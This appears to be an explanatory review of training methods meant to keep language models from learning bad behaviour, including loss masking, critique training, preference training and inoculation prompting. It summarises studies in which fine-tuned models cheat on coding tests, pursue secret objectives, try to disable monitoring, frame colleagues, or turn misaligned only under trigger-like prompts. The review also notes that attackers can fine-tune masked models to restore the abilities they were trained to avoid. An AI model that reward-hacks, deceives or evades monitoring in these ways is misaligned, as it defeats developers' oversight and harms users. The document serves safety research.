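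Even the best labels work only while the developer controls how people train and run the model. Li and colleagues normally mixed a few of their own examples into any fine-tuning data and added a symbol that prompted the model to start its safety check. After harmful fine-tuning, their model complied with 7% of harmful requests with both precautions in place and 79.5% with neither. A developer can't enforce these precautions on a model that anyone can download and alter.

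## Letting a model read bad examples without training it to produce them

If a training text contains a warning followed by insecure code, ordinary training teaches the model to write both. A developer can avoid this without deleting the code by using loss masking, which excludes the code's tokens from the loss. The model still reads those tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them.

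### A five-token example

Suppose a line from a code review has five tokens: "chmod", "777", "notes", "#" and "unsafe". The first three are a command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file called "notes". The "#" starts a comment, and "unsafe" is the reviewer's verdict. The developer marks "777", the dangerous setting, as a bad token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in ordinary training | Loss with "777" masked |
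|---|---|---|---|
| chmod | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 777 | 10% | 2.30 | 0 |
| notes | 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| # | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| unsafe | 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 |

With the mask, making "777" more probable after "chmod" doesn't lower the model's loss. But the model is still trained to predict "unsafe" with "777" in its context. Suppose another line is "chmod 600 notes # private", where 600 gives access only to the file's owner. The model can predict both comments well only if it can tell the two settings apart, so it has to learn something about what they do.

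The probability of "777" can still move from 10% despite the mask, because the model uses the same weights for every token. An update that helps it predict "unsafe" may also change what it writes after "chmod", so researchers have to measure whether masking keeps bad text out of a model's output.

### Masking and penalising

Wang and colleagues call their version of this idea Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate, or SLUNG. A classifier first gives each token a label *l*, which is 1 if the token is risky and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimises

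L = − Σ [ *lᵢ* × f(*xᵢ*) + (1 − *lᵢ*) × log p(*xᵢ* | *x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁*) ]

The second term is the ordinary loss, which now applies only to harmless tokens. The first term applies only to risky ones, and the researchers tried two choices for f:

- **Masking** sets f to 0, so a risky token adds nothing to the loss.
- **Unlikelihood** sets f to log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave the risky token. A risky token at 10% then adds 0.11 to the loss and one at 90% adds 2.30, so training pushes its probability down.

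Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed the unlikelihood penalty in 2019 to stop models from producing unwanted text. In SLUNG, the penalised text also serves as context for the harmless tokens that follow it.

### Recognising toxicity without writing it

To test SLUNG on toxic text, Wang and colleagues repeated the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining and replaced about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. These documents contained 212 million tokens, many of them in harmless sentences. A classifier scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for toxicity. The masking version masked the roughly 115 million tokens in sentences scoring above 0.0001. The unlikelihood version penalised only the 34 million tokens in sentences scoring above 0.99, because penalising the borderline sentences slightly harmed the model.

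Both versions wrote significantly less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents in the ordinary way, and were also better at recognising toxic comments. Perhaps this is because a masked model's internal activity at a toxic word doesn't have to help predict the next toxic word, so more of it can represent what the word means. The advantage remained after further training turned the models into assistants.

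Masking did not completely stop the model from learning to write toxic text. In shorter runs, as the researchers increased the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, the masked model became better at recognising toxicity. Its own writing also became more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training. The researchers trained only one model for each amount, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

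The model trained with the unlikelihood penalty was also worse than the masked one at predicting harmless Reddit posts, with a perplexity of 17.91 against 17.14 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty steered the model away from Reddit's style in general. Neither model got worse at predicting the ordinary text in the training data.

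### Describing an author without using the name

The second experiment used invented authors, so the model couldn't have known about them beforehand. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on short descriptions of the authors' lives and books and treated the names as risky tokens. They had in mind copyrighted text, which a developer might want a model to know about but not reproduce. They then asked the model about the authors, and GPT-4o graded its answers.

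| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masking | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

When asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, the model with ordinary training began its answer with her name, while the masked model answered, "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit."

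Remaining influence isn't a meaningful measure here, because the untrained model used names most often. It had no information about the authors and copied their names from the questions. Compared with ordinary training, masking cut the use of names by 88% and unlikelihood by 96%.

Surprisingly, masking worked almost as well as the penalty and brought the rate far below that of the untrained model. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 100%, so when training repeatedly raises the probability of other words, such as "she" and "her", but never that of a name, names probably become less likely.

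The restriction also made the model learn less about the authors than it would have from ordinary training. Ordinary training raised the share of fully correct answers by 24.7 percentage points. Masking kept about 70% of that gain and unlikelihood about 76%, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. A developer may accept that loss.

### Marking the bad tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used masking for nearly the opposite purpose. They wanted to keep models from learning medicine, which stood in for dangerous knowledge such as how to make biological weapons. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For some models, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. For others, they replaced each medical token with a blank symbol.

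The largest models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams, whereas the masked models in SLUNG learned a good deal from text they weren't trained to produce. A model learns about masked text only what helps it predict the unmasked text that follows. In the descriptions of authors, nearly everything after a name was unmasked and was about that person. In a medical article, the explanation of a disease is itself medical, so the mask covers it too.

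The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier using only their internal activity distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But the classifier struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models had mainly learned to separate tokens they were trained on from tokens they weren't. That might be enough for a model that only has to refuse medical questions, but a code reviewer has to know what is wrong with a particular line.

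Seeing the masked tokens did make the medical ability easier to restore. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest masked models needed fine-tuning on only about a quarter as much medical text as the largest models that had seen blanks. An attacker who can fine-tune a masked model may therefore be able to turn what it learned from reading the masked tokens into an ability to produce similar text.

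These methods also depend on the classifier that marks the tokens. If it misses a bad token, ordinary training teaches the model to produce it. If it marks a harmless one, masking wastes that token, and unlikelihood teaches the model to avoid it. Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Adding even a small amount of random error made the filtering much less effective. Marking tokens more aggressively could make up for a poor classifier, especially in larger models, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

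Misconduct is harder to mark than medical vocabulary. Advice to put a child's education savings into cryptocurrency may contain no objectionable words. A person or another model would have to judge the advice to be bad, and the developer would then have to mask the whole answer.

The SLUNG models had about 1 billion weights, far fewer than the models most people use, and were trained on the toxic text only at the end of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they were trying to keep knowledge out of the models, so their result doesn't show that larger models can learn more from masked text without producing it. Both sets of experiments measured the models' knowledge and word choice, and neither tested for emergent misalignment.

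### Training only on the criticism

Masking whole answers is easy in fine-tuning. Developers often compute the loss only on the assistant's replies and mask the user's messages. They can therefore put a bad answer in the user's message, ask what is wrong with it, and train the model only on the criticism:

L = − Σ log p(*cⱼ* | question, bad answer, *c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁*)

Here *c₁, c₂* and so on are the tokens of the criticism. Each can depend on the bad answer, but no token of the bad answer adds to the loss.

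Wang, Yue and Chen tried this on mathematics in *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025). They took 50,000 questions with answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. More than half of the answers contained errors. They fine-tuned three models, each with about 7 billion weights, on the critiques. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had checked, or GPT-4o's own answers. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

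| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Imitating checked answers | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Writing critiques of the original answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

All three models got worse when trained to imitate the flawed answers and better when trained to criticise them. If we count lost accuracy as the forbidden effect, the remaining influence for Qwen2.5-7B is −0.65. Training on critiques even beat training on GPT-4o's own answers. Critiques tend to be longer than answers, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept most of this advantage when trained only on short critiques.

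The researchers checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found mistakes in about 20%. The trained models also didn't become dependable critics of their own work, since they did worse when they criticised and revised their answers than when they answered directly.

It is much less clear that the method would work for misconduct. A critique of a wrong solution often explains the right method, so training a model to write critiques also trains it in correct mathematics. And a model that can solve a problem will usually give the right answer. But a model can give dangerous advice even when it is able to identify the danger. For example, the Gemini model that told a beginner nothing bad would happen on an ocean dive had mentioned the safety warnings in its reasoning.

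Criticism of bad conduct might still help if it includes a good alternative. A reviewer's comment could explain the danger of "777" and then give the safe setting, so that the model practises writing the safe version too. Researchers would have to compare these comments with ones that only identify the fault to tell whether recognition alone had helped.

### Bad answers as rejected options

Developers can also pair a bad answer with a better one and train the model to prefer the better one. In direct preference optimisation, a common way of doing this, each example consists of a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For each answer, the training program works out how much its log-probability has changed since training began. The loss is

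L = − log σ( β × (change for chosen − change for rejected) )

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. At the start both changes are 0, so the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer rises by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 1. The difference is 2, and the loss falls to 0.13.

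The rejected answer therefore isn't masked and affects the loss directly, as in unlikelihood training, but here the loss depends on how its probability changes relative to the chosen answer's. The loss would also be 0.13 if the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 1 and the rejected answer's fell by 3. Both answers would become less likely, so some third answer, possibly a worse one, would have to become more likely.

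A preference pair also doesn't explain why one answer is better, whereas a critique can. If rejected answers tend to be shorter, the model may learn to write longer answers and learn little about what was wrong with the short ones. But a preference pair directly trains the model to choose the better answer, while training on critiques relies on the model to apply what it has learned to its own behavior.

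In Roger's experiment with passwords, the model learned a little of the text that training only ever penalised, which is a reason for caution with both rejected answers and unlikelihood training. Masking, by contrast, gives no direct signal for or against the bad tokens. Developers can also use the pairs to train a separate model that grades answers.

### Training a model to recognise its own writing

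In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of recognition. They trained a model on 2,000 examples, each containing a news article and two summaries, one by the model itself and one by Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. The model was trained to answer "1" or "2" to identify its own summary. The summaries had nothing to do with misconduct.

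They also fine-tuned the models on data known to cause emergent misalignment, such as bad medical advice or stated preferences for unpopular art. They then measured how often the models answered untruthfully, gave misaligned answers to open questions, tried to disable monitoring, or tried to frame a colleague.

When self-recognition training followed the harmful training, it reversed most of the damage in GPT-4.1, lowering average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions worked about as well.

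Self-recognition training worked better as prevention. It was the only kind of harmless training that reduced all four measures of misalignment in GPT-4.1 when given before the harmful training. Training first on correct financial or medical advice left the model less truthful than the harmful training alone did. Self-recognition training reduced emergent misalignment but didn't eliminate it, and in Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, training on correct medical advice protected better against the effects of risky financial advice.

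The researchers also ran a version in which the "correct" answer was 1 or 2 at random. In two open models, training on this version worsened the misalignment from harmful fine-tuning, whether it came before or after that fine-tuning. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so the researchers couldn't measure them. The two versions used the same kind of summaries and differed only in the answer the models learned to give, so seemingly trivial labels can affect how a model behaves elsewhere.

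In another experiment, Tagade and colleagues collected a misaligned GPT-4.1's statements about itself and trained the original GPT-4.1 to produce them. The new model became about as misaligned as the one that wrote the statements, or slightly more so. It tried to disable monitoring and frame a colleague more often, but its answers to questions were less misaligned. Training on the original model's statements about itself had no similar effect.

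This result is a reason not to train another model to write a bad model's descriptions of itself, even if a developer hopes to use them as teaching material. It doesn't show that reading them is dangerous, because the new model was trained to speak as the misaligned one. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with the statements masked and a critique after each one. The result also comes from one model and one harmful dataset. Removing the alarming statements may not make the rest safe, because text from one model can pass on its traits to a copy of the same model even when the text seems unrelated to them.

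Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes from a weakening of the model's normal character, and that self-recognition training strengthens that character. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute explanations based on character. They found that a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour depended largely on how similar a test prompt was to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal activity. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and bad behaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always produced worse behaviour. The format of the training data also made a large difference. If they are right, self-recognition training still protects models, but perhaps not by strengthening their character.

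### Does learning to recognise misconduct change conduct?

A direct test would train one copy of a model to criticise bad answers and another to imitate the same answers, then compare how the two behave. Few experiments, if any, seem to have done this.

The closest work is probably *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), which trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. The researchers wrote 385 school-level questions, each with one true and one false answer. In each training example, the assistant gave one of these answers, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The full version trained the model to give the first answer, even when it was false, and then to assess it. Another version masked the first answer and trained only the assessment.

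They then gave the model longer tasks with a second objective that the prompt told it to keep secret. In one, it had to plan a day trip for a user while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. The researchers later asked the model about the second objective.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective. After the full training, it nearly always did, and it made false admissions at most 1% of the time. But learning to report misconduct did not make it less likely to carry out the secret objective.

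The masked version was much less useful. Admissions became far less frequent on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details of its objective on any of them. This is probably because the model had almost nothing left to learn. GPT-4.1 could already tell whether the answers were true 99% of the time, and a token with a probability of 99% adds only 0.01 to the loss. Training it only to give the false answers cut that accuracy to 72%, so in the full version the model was learning to be honest in a situation where it would otherwise often have lied.

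Masking bad examples protects the model from learning to produce them, but if this explanation is right, criticising examples that it already recognises as bad may teach it very little. Training the model to produce bad examples can make the lesson in honesty stronger, but after the full training, GPT-4.1 followed a developer's instruction over a conflicting one from a user 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li, Phuong and Tan traced the drop to the practice in giving false answers.

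The experiment provides less evidence about the model's own inclinations, because the secret objectives came from the prompt and the model may simply have been following instructions. Its training was also about factual errors, so it had never practised recognising or criticising the kind of misconduct in the tests.

Misaligned models can also recognise that they are misaligned. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them misaligned, with average ratings of 0.62 after training on trivia data and 0.36 after training on code. A model can evidently describe its bad behaviour and still continue it. But these models learned the behaviour first, so the result doesn't rule out that learning to recognise it beforehand would have made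 them more resistant to it.

The insecure-code data would be a good starting point for a direct test. One group of models would train on the 6,000 tasks as they are. A second would train to write a reviewer's comment after the same code, with the loss masked on the code itself. A third would train to write comments on secure code, to show whether any change comes from practising reviews in general. Researchers would then measure how well each group spots security holes, how often it writes them, and how it answers questions unrelated to programming. They should also include questions that look like the review data, because Li, Dai and colleagues' results suggest that any bad behaviour would be most common in response to those.

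## Training the model to link bad behaviour to a stated context

With loss masking, a developer has to find the bad tokens, and the model is not trained to write anything the mask covers. This is a drawback when a bad answer is also good in some way. For example, a program that cheats on its test may still be well-written Python. Inoculation prompting instead trains the model on the whole answer and adds text to the question that requests or permits the bad behaviour. The developer hopes that the model will learn to behave badly only when asked.

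### Asking for the bad behaviour

Suppose a company has thousands of answers to coding questions, all of them insecure. Inoculation prompting takes three steps:

1. Add a sentence to every training prompt, such as "Write code with a security hole."
2. Fine-tune the model on the original answers.
3. Leave the sentence out when customers use the model.

Ordinary fine-tuning would minimise −log p(insecure answer | question). With the added sentence, training minimises

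L = − log p(insecure answer | request, question)

Customers' questions arrive without the request, so what customers get depends on p(answer | question), which this training changes only indirectly.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at the same time and published their results in October 2025 under the same title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training prompt began "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, it often answered in Spanish, but without capitals.

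The next experiments studied emergent misalignment in models trained on the insecure code, on examples of reward hacking, or on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases. But the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code without being asked.

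Wichers and colleagues went after the narrow habit itself, and checked whether the model still learned something useful. They tried four kinds of flawed training data:

- Solutions to programming problems that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer.
- Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high score.
- Maths conversations in which the user was always right, which teaches a model to agree with users who are wrong.
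- Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive.

Suitable requests reduced the bad behaviour in all four tests. In the programming test, every solution in the training data was a cheat, yet with two of the four requests the model wrote correct solutions more often after training than before. It had presumably learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats. Training normally and then adding an instruction to behave well when people use the model was less effective.

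None of these experiments measured whether the model got better at recognising or criticising the bad behaviour. The permitted use was always to learn some other quality of the same answers.

### Why a request might protect the model

In the code review, the model gave the dangerous file setting "777" a probability of 10%. If the prompt first asks for a file that everybody can change, the probability might be 80%, which lowers the token's loss from 2.30 to 0.22. Each update pushes the token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push falls from 0.90 to 0.20. Training therefore changes the model less, and the change can depend on the request.

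Tan and colleagues' explanation is roughly that requesting a bad answer makes it less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. To test this, they gave meaningless prompts a meaning by training a small model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish. Using "You are Bob" in this second round protected against Spanish becoming a general habit about as well as an outright request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" gave weaker protection against capitals, for no clear reason.

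A member of Wichers's project gave a different explanation in an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. The team had originally thought that a model asked to cheat is obeying when it cheats, so it doesn't practise disobeying. The revised theory is that the request makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training on them doesn't strengthen a cheating character.

Both accounts predict that the more strongly a request brings out the behaviour before training, the better it will work. Wichers and colleagues measured how often the untrained model misbehaved under each candidate request and how well the same request protected the trained model. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the maths conversations and one of the programming models. In another programming model, no request produced any cheating before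 training, but the requests still gave some protection. This is hard to explain on either account, although a request can make cheating more likely without making it likely enough to appear in a sample of answers.

### Choosing the request

Developers can use the correlations to discard poor candidates with little effort, but small changes in wording matter more than theory would suggest. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with mistaken users much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. Tan and colleagues found that requests mentioning malice worked better than those mentioning only evil.

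The request must also describe the data accurately. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the training code was insecure only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. The plain "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave little protection. Adding that the assistant was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" worked, even without naming the token.

A developer therefore has to know roughly what is wrong with the data, and the model has to be able and willing to produce the bad behaviour on request. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers in a cipher it couldn't yet write, and inoculation prompting failed to stop it from learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting also failed on hate speech, which the model refused to produce when asked.

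Tan and colleagues' training program computed the loss only on the answer, not the request. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version that picked one of three requests at random for each example and trained on every token, including the request. This version suppressed other traits in the same answers more strongly, which is a drawback if the developer wants those traits.

Removing a bad behaviour doesn't always produce the desired one. A model that stops agreeing with a user's wrong answer should also give the right answer, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely did so on a maths test built to prevent shortcuts.

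### Cheating in reinforcement learning

Unlike in the experiments so far, a model in reinforcement learning writes its own answers, and training can reinforce the ones that cheat. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced that misalignment by 75 to 90%. If the models were hardly misaligned before they learned to cheat, the remaining influence is between 0.10 and 0.25.

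This is the method's most important result in practice, because it comes from the kind of training companies use on their products. Africa and Holmes (2026) report in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic has since used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

A general statement that cheating is allowed was enough in Anthropic's experiments, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed requests that named the exact cheat. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, thinks this may be because the model writes its own answers in reinforcement learning. Presumably, a model told that cheating is allowed cheats in ways that the statement makes likely, while a ready-made cheat may be one that the statement hardly suggests. However, Riché and colleagues point out that the request can also lead the model to try more cheating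 during training than it otherwise would.

### When the context comes back

Leaving out the request protects users only if nothing in their own prompts has the same effect. Tan and colleagues had already seen this protection fail when a plain system prompt about writing code brought misalignment back in their inoculated models. (A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation.) In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues showed how widespread the problem is. They call it conditional misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training material.

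The first case Dubiński and colleagues examined predates the name "inoculation prompting". When Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, they also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the questions so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Those models did not seem misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they reframed the same questions as coming from a user preparing class materials, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. One model, asked about gender roles, answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near 0% with or without the classroom framing. GPT-4o was barely affected, at 0.3%.

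The most dramatic case involves 90 innocuous facts that match the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions about Hitler all asked for the answer in an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten copies with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%. (That figure leaves out one copy in which inoculation had failed from the start.)

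The table takes the original GPT-4.1's rate as 0 and uses the rate after ordinary fine-tuning as E. For the classroom data, E is about 50%, the rate Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4.1.

| Training data and measure | E | Inoculated, usual prompt | Inoculated, context restored | Remaining influence, usual prompt | Remaining influence, context restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler facts, gives name as Hitler | 31% | usually 0–1% | near 100% | 0–0.03 | about 3.2 |
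| Hitler facts, misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Insecure code for teaching, misaligned answers | about 50% | near 0% | 7.1% | near 0 | about 0.14 |

With the context restored, inoculation increased the effect of the Hitler facts but still removed most of the effect of the insecure code. The ratios for the restored context are rough because E comes from models that didn't see the same prompt. Ordinary insecure-code models also get worse in a familiar setting (GPT-4o's rate rises from 20% to 65% when the questions evoke coding), so 0.14 may overstate how much of the effect remains.

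Sentences related to the training instruction also triggered the bad behaviour, so blocking the instruction itself, though easy, would not be enough. "When roleplaying, be funny!" made some copies of the model identify as Hitler 90% of the time and others never. "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training instruction, also produced substantial rates of identifying as Hitler. In models inoculated against insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", even "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. A user might well write one of these related prompts with no bad intentions.

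The problem is worse for some requests than for others. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated against the Hitler facts with a sentence about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, all the copies stopped identifying as Hitler, and only prompts very close to that sentence brought that identity back. Nobody seems able to predict how bad the problem will be for a given request.

### Mixing in good examples

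Developers can more simply mix good examples in with the bad ones or train on good ones afterwards. Most real training data already contains both. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in this approach.

In a set of 6,000 recipes, every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o trained on them gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

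The researchers also mixed the insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%. A system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string raised it to 25.0%. Cutting the insecure share to 20% lowered the rate with that prompt only to 22.3%. So a developer who checked such a model with ordinary questions would see almost nothing wrong with either mix.

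Training on good examples *after* the bad ones worked much better. With 10,000 helpful conversations added at the end, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, though this was still about ten times its rate without the prompt. This result might not hold for models that carry out long tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating models safety training based on conversations, which reduced misalignment in similar conversations to zero. But when the models acted as agents, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests.

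These results fit Li, Dai and colleagues' finding that bad behaviour is most common on prompts that resemble the training data. Good examples teach the model how to behave in the situations they cover. If those situations never resemble the ones in the bad examples, the model can learn both the good behaviour and the bad.

### Is the protection only a matter of the missing prompt?

A model may tie whatever it learns to any text that appears in every training prompt, whether or not that text requests the bad behaviour. In February 2026, Riché and Warncke tested this in seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a trait from appearing once the prompt is gone. This would also explain why inoculation sometimes suppresses traits the developer wants to keep.

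If a fixed prompt causes the problem, varying its wording should help. Doing so restored some of the wanted traits, but it often brought back the unwanted ones too. Riché and Warncke couldn't say how much of the usual benefit comes from the fixed prompt, because the amount depended heavily on the setup.

Linking the bad behaviour to a stated context can't be the whole benefit. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, which closely resembled an effective request but didn't mention any flaw in the code, gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Instructions such as "Answer in English" also did badly in Wichers and colleagues' tests. The best evidence is in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, which tested three models with 6.9 billion weights, two of them pretrained to be better aligned. A strong request cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to between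 0.2% and 0.3%, a remaining influence of at most 0.05, and requests for the bad trait worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the request was put back in the prompt. If training had only linked the behaviour to the request, restoring the request should have removed all the protection.

### Making the context harder to trigger

The method worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues accept that result and suggest three reasons their own models did worse: Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, they reasoned before answering, and cheating on a coding test is a milder offence than adopting Hitler's identity. But Anthropic tested its models without the training request, so the 75 to 90% reduction doesn't show what would happen if a user made the same request.

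Dubiński and colleagues tested two of these differences in ordinary fine-tuning. The training prompt told the model to get trivia wrong and to handle everything else truthfully. GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under that prompt in one version, and on answers written by a different model in the other. The researchers removed every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that GPT-4.1 would have something to learn from its own answers.

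With the training prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. In a parallel test, training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so a developer can't count on this method.

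To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers, with or without the reasoning that had led to them. Under the restored prompt, 3.1% of its answers were misaligned when the training text included the reasoning, and 6.3% when it didn't. The reasoning may act as a longer inoculation, because it includes the statement that the user wants a wrong answer. In a baseline where the other model hadn't reasoned before answering, the rate was 18.4%. Most of the improvement on that baseline therefore occurred even when the reasoning was left out of the training text, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

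Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, changed the training mixture instead. They inoculated most of the examples but kept 5% clean, showing the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They paired the clean examples with many different prompts, including unrelated text and instructions opposed to the bad behaviour, and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training. This directly teaches the model what to do when nobody has asked for anything bad.

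Across six combinations of models and traits, this stratified version produced less unwanted behaviour than plain inoculation under every kind of prompt that didn't ask for it, and it kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the clean examples under the usual request helped less, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. Leaving bad examples in the clean set did a lot of harm, while attaching a request to clean examples did little, so when a developer is unsure about an example, it is safer to inoculate it.

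An explicit request still brought the behaviour back. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by replacing some of the bad answers paired with the request in the training data with good ones, and the behaviour fell roughly in line with the share of bad answers left. They also made the behaviour depend largely on a password that the developer's software would delete from users' messages.

### A word that users cannot type

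Ordinary English has too many near-synonyms for a developer to block. A new token avoids this problem, since the developer can decide what it means and then make it unavailable to users. Tan and colleagues found that meaningless prompts don't inoculate, so the model has to learn what the token means before it sees the bad examples.

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to teach a model with 120 billion weights to link bad behaviour to a stated context. They wrote about 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in a special quarantine mode, marked by a new token, and behave well everywhere else. A typical document showed an AI playing down the symptoms of a possible heart attack, followed by a researcher's note that the AI would normally tell the user to call the emergency services. After midtraining the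 model on these documents, they fine-tuned it on risky advice about money, medicine and extreme sports, with a system prompt saying that it was in quarantine mode.

The table gives misalignment rates after that training. The last column uses the model's rate of 0.02 before the risky advice as N.

| Midtraining and prompt in use | Risky advice | Broad misalignment | Remaining influence, broad |
|---|---|---|---|
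| No special midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| The same, told it is in "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| The same, told it is in "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| The same, told it is in "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

Midtraining on the documents removed more than half of the broad misalignment. Plain inoculation prompting, which requires no midtraining, did about as well on that measure and better on risky advice. Ordinary English words for the same idea as the special token undid most of the documents' benefit, even when the token itself was absent.

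The method was also hard to tune. It didn't work consistently in a model with 30 billion weights, and in one with 550 billion it reduced broad misalignment but not risky advice. Using six times as many documents made the results worse. Documents about harmless quirks, such as an AI that, when in quarantine mode, relates everything to baking, achieved about two thirds of the reduction in broad misalignment. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having a separate context, whatever the documents said about it.

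Midtraining did better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement-learning test that rewarded only risky advice. The model trained on the full range of documents stayed close to zero misalignment in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But inoculation prompting did better when the task also rewarded following formatting instructions.

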